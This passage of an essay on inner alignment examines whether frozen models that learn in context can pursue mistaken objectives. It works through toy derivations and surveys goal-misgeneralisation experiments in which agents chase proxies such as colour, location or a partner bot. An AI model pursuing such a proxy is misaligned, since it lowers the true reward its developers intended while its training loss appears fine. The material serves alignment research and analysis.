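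Even then, the learner can predict poorly. If the first items are normally distributed, its prediction averages one fifth of the true value, however long the context. In a sequence of single numbers that keep the same size and may only change sign, let x be the first number. The layer predicts the true next value multiplied by c·x², where training has fixed the constant c. A perfect prediction would need c = 1/x², which differs between sequences. Squared error gives the most weight to sequences with large numbers, so training sets a small constant, c = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶]. For a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², this equals 3σ⁴/15σ⁶, or 1/(5σ²). The average of x² is σ², so the average multiplier is 1/5. When the non-zero numbers in all the first items have the same size, one constant works for every sequence and the layer learns to predict correctly.

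Zheng and colleagues also examined a case outside their conditions, in which every sequence begins with a list of ones. They proved that the trained layer does not then perform plain gradient descent on least squares. In their simulations, it seemed to do something related after rescaling the inputs. The training objective was to predict the next item in both cases, but changing the first item led to a different inner learner. This supports the earlier claim that training constrains what the inner learner does, but the training loss alone does not determine it.

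### How much of this carries over to language models

Critics find the evidence for gradient descent in activations weak outside these small models. Their first objection is that it relies on linear layers. A gradient step for a linear model is a simple linear operation on the new input, so it is not very surprising that a linear layer can perform it. In von Oswald and colleagues' first paper, the match with gradient descent worsened when they put softmax back. Deeper linear networks matched a variant of gradient descent rather than the plain algorithm. The variant, which the researchers called GD++, also transforms the inputs and has extra constants to tune. A sceptic can reply that some version of gradient descent will fit if researchers have enough freedom to adjust the algorithm.

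The second study answers part of this. Its researchers replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. The models lost little accuracy if the items were long enough lists of numbers, except when the replaced layer was the first, which does the joining. This result holds for synthetic sequences, and von Oswald and colleagues say the phenomenon needs more study outside their controlled setting.

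Another objection is that "gradient descent on an inner loss" is a poor description of the inner learner if it mostly chooses among abilities the weights already contain. Suppose a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, and then gives Kenya. Fitting a curve to the first two pairs can't produce Nairobi. The model learned Kenya's capital in training, and the examples mainly show which of many possible questions the user is asking. Most learning from prompts may be of this kind.

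*Learning without training*, the 2025 paper discussed earlier, shows that a transformer's response to context is equivalent to a change of weights. This equivalence does not by itself identify anything that the change improves, because adding irrelevant or misleading text to a prompt also changes the output, and one can describe that as a change of weights too.

*Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pretrained language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each model read a series of sentences labelled 0 or 1 and had to label a new one. The researchers derived the labels from the model's own activations so that it could not guess them from familiar categories. A model represents each sentence as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as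 the coordinates of a point in space. The researchers chose a direction in that space and labelled each sentence according to which side of the middle it fell on along that direction.

The models learned these labels well only when their representations of the sentences varied a lot along the chosen direction. When the representations varied little along it, even hundreds of examples gave little improvement. Since the weights determine how a model represents sentences, training had left a lasting limit on what these models could learn from a prompt.

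Xiong and colleagues then compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning procedures that worked from the same activations. The answers were best predicted by a prototype learner, which averages the activations for each label and assigns a new sentence to the nearer average. Gradient descent, which adjusts a dividing line after every error, predicted them less well. Some of the alternatives would have labelled the sentences more accurately than the models did, so the models were not making the best use of their representations.

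This is evidence against gradient descent as a general account of learning in language models, but only for one kind of task. The prototype learner's first place among six candidates doesn't show that the models compute averages internally. A prototype learner can also be said to optimise something, since an average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the points it summarises. Nearly every learner has an inner objective in that loose sense, but there is little evidence that real language models contain a distinct objective that researchers could find in the network.

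Conclusion A requires only that a model improves at something during a run and that its weights determine what it improves at, so it does not depend on the stricter notion. The language models in this study meet both conditions. These conditions are not enough to support claims that a frozen model will pursue a mistaken goal persistently and across many situations, because a learner that assembles a rough rule for each prompt may have no such goal.

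### Byrnes's objection

A separate dispute concerns how far learning with fixed weights can go. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that activations can imitate a small number of weight updates, citing results from von Oswald and colleagues, but denies that they can support open-ended learning. His examples of open-ended learning include a network that learns an Atari game from a random start and a person who spends twenty years becoming an expert. Such learners keep changing themselves, with each change building on earlier ones, and end up with concepts they did not have before. To imitate the Atari learner, a frozen transformer would have to reproduce in its activations what millions of updates do to another network's weights. Byrnes thinks no transformer that developers could train in practice would manage this.

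Byrnes imagines developers removing all linear algebra from a language model's training data and later putting several textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, though nobody has run the experiment. His reason is that a transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and within one pass later layers cannot send results back to earlier ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. If too many new ideas build on one another in this way, the model runs out of layers before it can work through them all in one pass. In his view, notes do not solve the problem because they are more text that the model must interpret with the same weights on the next pass.

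Others in the discussion reply that notes do send results from later layers back to earlier ones. The last layer's output can determine the next written token, which the first layer reads on the following pass. A model that had grasped what a matrix is could write itself an explanation. Transformers also cache activations from earlier tokens, and after such an explanation the cache might hold a usable representation of the new concept, much as changed weights would. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit it and to look for a better one when it gets stuck.

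Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain good explanations. Both sides also acknowledge a technical difficulty. The early layers can read only the early-layer part of the cache, so the results of deep processing reach them only through the written tokens, each of which carries little information. The reply's main defender concedes that present models are bad at this kind of learning and claims only that further scaling could plausibly produce it.

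Byrnes suggests an experiment that would help distinguish learning from copying. Researchers would record an agent as it learns a game, stop the recording well before the agent reaches its best play, and train a transformer to continue such recordings. If the frozen transformer then played better than anything in the recording, it would have learned how to learn. If it stopped at the agent's last recorded level, it might only have copied the agent's strategies. Byrnes knows of no convincing result in which the transformer surpassed the recording. The bandit and maze agents described earlier do not settle the question, since they learned new instances of a familiar task.

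If Byrnes is right, the argument about frozen models is correct but covers less. A frozen model could still optimise for the wrong thing within a task, and the training loss would not correct it, but its learning could not take it far beyond what training gave it. Systems that could go further would have to change their weights during use, so Premise 2 would be false of them. We would then have to ask what their continuing updates favour, which may differ from what the original training loss favoured.

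If the reply is right, the premises could be true of a system that learns for months. Its understanding of its task could change a lot through notes and cached activations, and no gradient step would respond to the change. People could at least read the notes, though not the cached activations.

Some designs fall between these cases. In one, a second trained network reads a document and immediately outputs a small set of extra weights for a language model. This changes the language model's effective weights during use, so premise 2 is false. But nobody computes the training loss on the model's current behaviour, and the second network's own weights are frozen. If the extra weights push the model towards the wrong objective, the training loss does not correct that either.

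## The reply that training has already fixed the model's dispositions

Someone can accept all four premises of the argument and still think the missing pressure doesn't matter. The frozen weights determine what the model does after every possible history of inputs. They also determine how it learns within a run, because that learning means behaving differently after different histories. If training produced a good way of learning, freezing the weights preserves it.

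The inference rule given earlier makes this precise. Applying it step by step from the blank starting state gives

h(t) = F(x(1), x(2), …, x(t); θ*),

where F stands for t applications of the function f. The hidden state, and with it the model's next action, depends only on the inputs so far and on weights that stay the same. One can picture F as an enormous table with a row for every history. After n pulls, the slot-machine agent has one of 4ⁿ histories behind it, because each pull has two possible arms and two possible results, and the table gives its next choice for each. (If the agent chooses partly at random, the table gives probabilities.) When the agent's behaviour changes during a run, the agent has moved from one row to another, and the table is still as training left it.

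Training also scored the agent on all hundred pulls together, so it selected for how the agent's choices changed as results came in. On this view, the inner learner is part of what training produced, and nothing more is needed to keep it behaving as it was trained to, just as nothing is needed to keep a glass fragile after it leaves the factory.

Philosophers call fragility a disposition because it concerns what an object would do in certain conditions, in this case shatter if struck. A glass can be fragile without ever shattering. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) calls the properties of the glass that would help cause the shattering the "causal basis" of its fragility, and *Three theses about dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) holds that all dispositions have such a basis. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) uses this idea to define dispositions. Roughly,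 an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it has some intrinsic property that, if the object kept it long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. Lewis added the condition about keeping the property because a test can destroy the disposition it is testing. In his example, a sorcerer will make a fragile glass unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. A frozen model is a simpler case because its weights are the causal basis, its input is the stimulus, and no input changes the weights. Training is then like annealing a new glass joint, which makes the joint less fragile and leaves it that way afterwards.

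### Compiling a way of learning

Research on meta-learning supports the reply with an account of what training leaves in the weights. Take a coin whose bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The first toss is heads. To find the chance that the second will be heads too, a statistician would use Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the biases that made the observed result more likely, and then average over all of them:

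P(heads after one head) = ∫ p · p dp / ∫ p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

After any number of tosses, the same calculation gives (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule.

A network can acquire this rule without calculating any integrals. Suppose a developer trains it to predict the next toss of many thousands of such coins. The loss is the log loss, −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the actual result. Two thirds of the sequences that begin with heads continue with heads, because coins that favour heads are more likely to begin that way. The network can't see the bias, so after one head the prediction with the lowest average loss is 2/3. The same reasoning applies to longer histories. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe such training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule, so ordinary training can turn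 a hard inference problem into curve fitting.

This is called amortisation. Training spreads a difficult computation over many episodes, and the trained network then applies the result with little compute. In a passage of his 2002 thesis that gwern quotes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Michael Duff described the search for the best policy as "compiling" a learning strategy, which can then be "loaded" into an agent. The agent executes this strategy during a run and does not have to work out how to learn.

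Ortega and colleagues illustrated this by training a recurrent network of only 20 units on sequences of ten coin tosses. In theory, the network needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails so far, and the possible pairs of numbers can be drawn as a grid of points. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, the plot closely resembled that grid.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the best possible strategy. In ten tasks, a network predicted the next observation, such as a coin toss or a draw from a normal distribution. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden parameters. The researchers trained ten networks for each task and compared them with the best strategy, using their predictions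 in the prediction tasks and their rewards in the bandits. After training, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the best strategies. Networks that had behaved differently early in training also converged on the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues then examined how the networks produced these results. They trained another network to translate each network's memory states into the states of the best strategy, such as counts of heads and tails, and checked that the translated states led to the same outputs. This worked well, but translating in the opposite direction sometimes failed. The researchers suspect that the trained networks store more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the best strategy is in the same state after both, but a trained network's state may differ. Training does not explicitly penalize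 keeping the extra information.

These results support the reply about as strongly as any could, since training fixed a way of learning that was very nearly the best for the task. But Mikulik and colleagues note that the network must be able to represent the best strategy and that training must find it. In Duan and colleagues' bandit problem with 50 arms, the network could represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning found, and freezing such a network preserves the worse strategy.

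### A coin that switches

Suppose training succeeds and the network follows Laplace's rule exactly. The developer freezes its weights and shows it a coin that lands heads 90 times in a row. Someone then swaps the coin for one that always lands tails. After ten tails, the network has seen 90 heads in 100 tosses, so it gives heads a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89.

After t tails, the probability of heads is 91/(92 + t). It falls to one half after 90 tails and drops below that only at the 91st. The table compares these predictions with those of the same rule applied only to the tosses since the switch.

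| Tails since the switch | Probability of heads, counting all tosses | Probability of heads, counting only tosses since the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

A predictor can do nearly as well as the last column without being told when the switch happened. If every training coin had switched once to a new random bias, at a point equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, the best prediction after 90 heads and ten tails would be about 0.09. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), researchers trained networks on sequences in which the source of the data could change, so the networks also had to infer when it changed. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues write in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) that networks can learn to predict optimally in that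 setting too. gwern gives a similar example, in which the reward in a T-shaped maze sometimes changes sides during training. An agent trained there might learn to count its recent failures and change direction after a certain number.

The frozen coin predictor never had such training. Its developer can still compute the training loss on the new tosses. Laplace's rule gives ten tails in a row after 90 heads a probability of about one in 19 trillion, which is a log loss of about 44 bits, compared with about 3.5 for the rule that starts again at the switch. As with the slot machine that swaps its arms, training on such sequences would have led to a different rule, but after freezing, the loss only measures the predictor's errors and doesn't change its rule.

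The rule also has no check that would treat such an improbable run as a sign that the coin has changed. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this as a general limitation of agents that become Bayes-optimal through training, meaning that they do as well as possible on average over their training tasks. They act in new situations as though they knew how uncertain to be, while people often behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. The paper proposes changing the training so that agents become sensitive to such situations.

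The predictor is still applying the rule it learned. Every training coin had a constant but unknown bias, and for such a coin 0.89 is the right probability whatever the order of the tosses. The reply is therefore correct that freezing preserved the learning rule exactly, but it also preserved the rule's assumption of a constant bias, which is wrong in this example. A wrong objective, such as the green-light agent's preference for turquoise, would persist in the same way.

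### Histories that training never scored

Freezing the weights fixes every row of the imagined table, but the training loss was computed on only some of them. A hundred coin tosses have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible outcomes. Genewein and colleagues trained their coin predictors on 256,000 sequences of this length. The sequence of 90 heads followed by ten tails was almost certainly not among them, because even among training sequences that begin with 90 heads, only about one in 19 trillion continues with ten tails.

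A real network might therefore depart from Laplace's rule on this sequence. Ortega and colleagues warn that a network's response to a combination of input and memory that never occurred in training depends on how well it generalises, which matters especially for sequences longer than those in training. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that networks also retain information about the order of the tosses, which could make them respond to ten tails at the end faster or slower than the rule would.

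The network's weights fix its response to any history, but training compared that response with alternatives on only some histories. The reply is most reassuring for those histories. For the rest, "training fixed the response" may mean only that the final weights happen to produce it, and whether it is a good response depends on how trained behaviour generalises.

Developers may not know which way of learning they have fixed. In the coin experiments, the experimenters chose the tasks, but Ortega and colleagues show that a network with limited memory can also learn to learn from one long stream of data that nobody has divided into tasks. The network's memory repeatedly returns to some state, and each return can act as the start of a new task. They caution that it is hard to control what such a network will learn to do. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe the largest AI models as having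 been implicitly meta-trained on an unknown and complex mixture of data sources.

### What a prompt can change

A defender of the reply can answer that trained weights often impose firm limits even on unfamiliar inputs, and Genewein and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and a transformer with one attention layer to predict flips of coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform distribution. They then froze the weights and looked for a short prompt that would adapt each network to each of two new sets of coins. Every coin in the first set had a bias of 0.2, while the second set was split evenly between coins with a bias of 0.2 and coins with a bias of 0.8.

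An ordinary prompt here is a sequence of heads and tails. The researchers tried all 64 sequences of six tosses, and none made the networks' predictions optimal even for the single bias of 0.2. They also tried soft prompts, made of lists of numbers that are fed directly into the network in place of tosses and adjusted by gradient descent. Six lists made both networks optimal for the single bias, but no soft prompt did so for the mixture, even with 25 lists. Changing the networks' weights did work for the mixture.

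Laplace's rule helps to explain the failure of ordinary prompts on the mixture. The best predictor for the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 at the start and 0.68 after one head. Putting a heads and b tails in the prompt changes Laplace's rule to

(heads + a + 1)/(tosses + a + b + 2).

Laplace's rule starts at 0.5 only if a and b are equal. After one head, it then gives (a + 2)/(2a + 3), which is at most 2/3. Its predictions can differ much more from those of the best predictor for the mixture after more flips. After six heads and four tails, the best predictor gives 0.76, while Laplace's rule without a prompt gives 0.58.

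This counts heavily against conclusion B, that nothing in gradient descent constrains the inner objective. The researchers used gradient descent to search for inputs that would make the frozen networks learn differently, but the trained weights still limited how much they could change that learning.

Another result in the same study weakens the general claim that fixed weights mean narrow behaviour. Genewein and colleagues gave soft prompts to a transformer whose weights were still random. With a suitable prompt of six lists of numbers, it predicted tosses of coins with uniformly distributed bias almost as well as Laplace's rule. Its predictions quickly worsened after about 50 tosses, the length for which the researchers had tuned the prompt. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. People who use a language model can normally enter only ordinary text, so they have less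 control than these researchers did. Still, the right input made the transformer learn in a fairly complex way, even though no training had selected its weights for that purpose.

### Fixed wiring and changing programs

A general-purpose computer is the extreme case. Its fixed wiring and its input together determine everything it does. Yet the same computer can play chess, calculate wages or send spam, because the program is part of its input. An engineer who knew the wiring perfectly would still have to see the program to know what the computer would do, so the fact that its dispositions are fixed gives almost no assurance about how it will behave.

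Genewein and colleagues show that a predictor can have similar flexibility, at least in theory. They consider Solomonoff's mixture, an idealised predictor that takes account of every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If a program can describe a source of data, then prompting this predictor with a long enough sample from the source makes it imitate the source as closely as one likes. Such a prompt may have to be very long, and nobody knows whether a short one would always be enough.

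The coin predictor, which uses Laplace's rule, never learns a strict alternation between heads and tails. After 50 repetitions of the pair, it still gives heads a probability of 51/102, or one half. Solomonoff's mixture would soon predict the next toss with near certainty. Both predictors respond to history by a fixed rule, but Solomonoff's rule lets that history change its predictions far more.

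Trained language models fall somewhere between them. As described earlier, Xiong and colleagues found lasting limits on the labels that eight such models could learn from a prompt. But a model that follows written instructions can do many different tasks with the same weights. Only experiments can show how far a long context changes a particular model's behaviour.

This flexibility can affect the inner objective. If training has given a model the disposition to pursue whatever goal its instructions describe, that disposition can stay constant while the goal changes with every prompt. The model's output can also affect what it does later, if it writes notes and then reads them or takes actions that determine what it observes next. Its history can therefore become very different from anything that training scored, partly because of its own actions, even though its weights stay fixed.

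### What the reply establishes

Conclusion B is false even for a very flexible model. If training created something like a general-purpose computer, it would still have determined how that computer interprets its programs. For some models, on some unfamiliar histories, this constraint may be too weak to keep the objective close to what the developers intended. Showing that would require evidence about those models, because it does not follow from their weights being frozen.

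The reply is compatible with conclusion A, that the training loss does not correct the model during deployment. Both depend on the fact that the loss no longer changes the weights. This keeps the model's dispositions fixed, but it also means the loss can't repair a disposition that turns out badly. gwern's essay describes systems in which a slow outer process keeps a fast inner one in check. A company can manage itself by any internal measure, such as daily users, but if that measure stops leading to profits, the company eventually goes bankrupt. This check works only while the company is exposed to the market. A frozen model is more like a company that developed its habits under competition and then received a permanent subsidy. The habits may continue to serve it well, but if they don't, competition will no longer remove them.

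## The reply that trained behaviour generalises

Freezing a model preserves its response to every history, including the many that training never scored. One could reply that training shapes those responses too, because trained behaviour generalises. If a developer trains on enough varied episodes, a model can't do well by memorising what to do in each one. It has to learn something that works in all of them, and they have the intended objective in common. A model that has learned to pursue this objective in thousands of different episodes should pursue it in the next one too, so past selection would constrain the frozen model even in conditions that nobody tried.

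The slot-machine agent supports this reply, since its counter tends to lead it to the better arm on machines it has never played. But the reply assumes that the training episodes had only the intended objective in common. Some other quantity, a proxy, may have risen and fallen with the reward throughout training, and a model that learned to pursue it would have scored just as well.

### A bandit with two features

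A constructed example is simple enough to show exactly what happens in that case. It is a version of Leike's bandits without visible rewards, in which an agent is inner misaligned if its implicit reward function is wrong for the machine it is playing. Each pull of an arm shows the agent two numbers, a and b. The reward equals a, but nothing tells the agent so. It estimates the reward of each pull as

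estimate = u·a + v·b,

where u and v are weights. The agent keeps a running average of these estimates for each arm in its hidden state. After trying both arms equally often, it pulls the one with the higher average. To keep the mathematics short, the developer builds in the averaging and the choosing, so training sets only u and v.

During training, a varies with mean 0 and variance 1, and b always equals a. The training loss is half the average squared error of the estimate:

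L = ½ E[(u·a + v·b − a)²].

Since b equals a, the estimate is (u + v)·a, which is exact whenever u + v = 1. The weights (1, 0), which ignore b, give zero loss, as do (0, 1), which ignore a, and (1/2, 1/2). The developer starts both weights at zero and uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each step changes u and v by the same amount because the two inputs are always identical, so training ends at (1/2, 1/2).

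The developer freezes these weights. The agent estimates every reward correctly on any new machine where a and b are still equal, so the reply holds for a large class of machines the agent has never played.

Now suppose the agent plays a machine where one arm shows (1, 0) on average and the other shows (0, 3), with independent noise of variance 1 added to each number. The average true reward is 1 for the first arm and 0 for the second. The agent gives each number a weight of 1/2, so it values the arms at 0.5 and 1.5. While it explores by pulling both arms equally often, its average true reward is 0.5 per pull. After one pull of each arm, it chooses the worse arm with probability 0.84, so its average true reward on the next pull is 0.16. After four pulls of each arm, that average is 0.02, and it approaches 0 with more pulls.

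The agent is learning successfully by its own estimate of reward, which rises from an average of 1 during exploration to 1.5. But it collects less true reward than an agent that learned nothing and kept pulling arms at random would have, even though the training loss was zero when training ended.

The same weights would do no harm on many other machines, because a proxy causes trouble only where pursuing it leads to a different choice than pursuing the true reward would. If the second arm showed (0, 0.5), for example, the agent would value the arms at 0.5 and 0.25 and settle on the better one.

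### Rare episodes that separate the features

Developers can add episodes in which the two features differ. Suppose that in a share p of training episodes, b is independent of a, still with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of a·b is then 1 − p instead of 1, and gradient flow follows the equations

du/dt = (1 − u) − (1 − p)v

dv/dt = (1 − p)(1 − u) − v.

These are easier to solve for the sum and the difference of the weights. Adding and subtracting the equations gives

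d(u + v)/dt = (2 − p)(1 − (u + v))

d(u − v)/dt = p(1 − (u − v)).

Both quantities start at 0 and approach 1, but at very different speeds:

u + v = 1 − e^(−(2−p)t) and u − v = 1 − e^(−pt).

If p is small, the sum gets very close to 1 within a few units of time, while the difference may take hundreds. Once the sum has settled, the weights are close to

u = 1 − e^(−pt)/2 and v = e^(−pt)/2.

With p above 0, u and v eventually reach (1, 0), the intended objective. The agent assigns a value of u to the arm at (1, 0) and 3v to the arm at (0, 3), so it prefers the wrong arm as long as 3v is greater than u. This lasts until e^(−pt) falls to 1/2, when pt is ln 2, or about 0.69. That takes about 69 units of time if p is 1% and about 693 if p is 0.1%, or roughly 1,400 and 14,000 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

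The following table gives the course of training for p = 1%.

| Training time | Weights on a and b | Value given to (1, 0) | Value given to (0, 3) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.43 | 0.0023 |
| 30 | 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.0014 |
| 69 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0006 |
| 200 | 0.93 and 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |

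By time 5, the loss has fallen by more than 99%, and a developer might reasonably stop training. But the agent would still choose the wrong arm on the new machine. The loss is low because a wrong weight on b adds to it only in the one episode in a hundred where b differs from a.

Training for longer does not always solve this. Suppose the developer adds a weight regularisation penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²) to the loss. The difference u − v now approaches p/(p + λ) instead of 1, while for small λ the sum still ends close to 1. If p is less than about λ, the agent prefers the wrong arm however long training continues. With λ at 1% and p at 0.1%, the weights end near (0.54, 0.45), and the separating episodes never outweigh the penalty.

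Episodes that separate one proxy from the reward also don't reduce reliance on another. Suppose the arms show a third number, c, that equals a in every training episode, while b is independent in a share p of them. If the weights start at zero and there is no penalty, they end at 1/2 on a, 0 on b and 1/2 on c.

Training therefore constrains the inner objective to the extent that it included episodes that distinguished between the candidate objectives, and gave those episodes enough weight to affect the result. The constraint can then hold far beyond the training data. For example, an agent with weights (1, 0) chooses correctly between the arms at (1, 0) and (0, 3) even if it never saw a similar pair in training.

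### Goal misgeneralisation in trained agents

Researchers have produced the same kind of failure in neural networks that learned to play simple games. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

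Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102, leaving out trials in which the red line blocked the route to the gem. Leike's *What is inner alignment?* describes the experiment with different objects (a yellow gem in training, then a yellow star and a red gem in the test) but reports the same preference for colour over shape. He concedes that it is in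 a way unreasonable to expect the agent to know which feature matters. Nothing in its training indicated whether the developers wanted yellow things or lines.

Some of the agents kept a proxy even when training gave evidence against it. In one maze, the reward was cheese in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. The agents improved as the region grew, but they continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, agents were rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. An agent trained with many chests and few keys kept collecting keys it didn't need when keys were plentiful.

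In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that fairly limited variety in the coin's position could be enough. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. This favours the reply, because most of the test positions never occurred in training.

They also gave an example in which the conditions changed only because the agent ran for longer. The agent collected apples on a grid where monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. During training, each episode lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was usually wise. Over 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept spending time on shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did almost as well as one trained on 200-step episodes.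 A frozen model that works on one task for a long time could have the same problem if its training episodes were short.

These experiments are several years old and used small agents. They mostly show a fixed policy misgeneralising, without in-context learning. Langosco and colleagues' networks had no memory, so they could not improve from experience within a run, and the researchers write that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The experiments show that a network with low training loss can still have an unintended goal, but not that an inner learner gets better at pursuing one.

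One of Shah and colleagues' examples comes closer to inference-time learning. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for each correct visit, lost reward for each wrong one, and could observe its past rewards. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared, so it acquired information within an episode. The researchers then paired it with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following the bot and scored far worse than an agent that moved randomly.

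The agent's input included the negative rewards, so it had the information needed to detect its mistake. But the bot was always right during training, so the agent had never needed to stop relying on it.

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent whose training never stopped. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it became competent, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Further weight updates eventually taught it to leave enough trees standing. A frozen model gets no such updates, so it lacks this direct pressure. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could never regrow once all were cut, the agent still cut down the last tree, and no later update could help it.

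### How much separation is enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the equivalent of p, the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the proxy, in three maze games. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys and chests. They tried shares between 0.001% and 10%, as well as 0% and 100%, then tested the agents only on levels that separated the goal from the proxy.

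With ordinary training, the agents in the corner and keys games pursued the proxy unless about 10% of training levels separated the goals. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Much longer training made the agents in the dish game only slightly more robust. The two-feature bandit predicts that ten times as much training should make up for having a tenth as many separating levels, so its exact trade-off does not carry over to these networks. The results do match its broader prediction that training can include separating levels but too few to change the outcome.

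Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a general result. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that pursuing the proxy lowers the return in only a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy then falls short of the best average return by at most α. If α is no greater than ε, and training stops as soon as an agent is within ε of the best average return, training can produce this agent. They don't establish how likely this is.

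As a remedy, they propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return on a level and the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the method selects more of those levels. In the bandit, this would amount to raising p. Raising it from 0.1% to 10% would cut the time before the agent prefers the right arm from about 693 units to about 7.

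The regret-based methods generally did better than ordinary training. In the corner game, all of them produced agents that looked for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The most advanced method, which also made small changes to existing levels, worked in all three games with any share of such levels above zero if a separate program calculated the best possible return exactly. When it had to estimate that return from the agent's own past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. It also had nothing to select if no separating levels occurred in training and its changes could not create any.

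The approach assumes that the reward is correct in these unusual levels, and that developers can train on them before deployment.

### Inductive bias

Training can favour one network over another even when their losses are equal. This tendency is called inductive bias, and the bandit with p = 0 shows how much it can matter. Gradient flow increases u and v together, so the difference between them never changes. If the developer starts the weights at (0.6, −0.4) instead of zero, training ends at (1, 0), the intended objective, but if she starts them at (−0.4, 0.6), it ends at (0, 1). The training data and the final loss are the same either way.

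The units of the input also affect the final weights. Suppose the weights start at zero, but the developer supplies b in units that make its numbers three times as large. A given change in the weight on b now has three times the effect on the estimate, and the gradient on that weight is also three times as large. Training ends with weights of 0.1 on a and 0.9 on b, measured in the original units. If she instead makes the numbers for b a third of their original size, the weights end at 0.9 and 0.1. The agent then values the arm at (1, 0) at 0.9 and the arm at (0, 3) at 0.3, so it picks the better one even though no training episode separated a from b.

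A lack of separating episodes therefore does not guarantee failure. Shah and colleagues argue that when two goals fit a real network's training data, training could produce either, but inductive bias usually makes one much more likely. They illustrate the possibilities with an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's earlier choices. The customer dislikes stops most of all, and also dislikes high prices and night flights. Because she always chose the flight without stops, her choices also fit the hypothesis that she enjoys expensive night flights. Her choices alone cannot rule out that hypothesis, but an inductive bias towards common preferences would.

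Researchers know only roughly which goals neural networks tend to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or provides reward more often. For instance, an agent collects keys before it opens chests, so it reaches the proxy before the real source of reward. The preference for colour in the yellow-line maze seems to reflect a bias towards a particular feature. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and notes that the line and the gem were slightly different shades of yellow, so the agent was not just matching one exact colour.

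Even two parts of one system can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent was trained together with a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the agent had shared the critic's proxy, it would have stayed beside the wall, but it kept running right in all 114 cases. They conclude that the two components have different inductive biases.

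Inductive bias counts both for and against the reply. It can lead a network to the intended objective even when other objectives also fit the training data, and this may be part of why training works as well as it does. But a developer who relies on it has to know which objective the network will favour.

### Learners that transfer to new tasks

The best evidence for the reply comes from agents that learn within a run and face tasks unlike those used in training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to make up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what went wrong, which stayed in its context for the next attempt. As in Duan and colleagues' experiments, training counted reward from later attempts as well as the current one, and the weights stayed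 fixed at test time.

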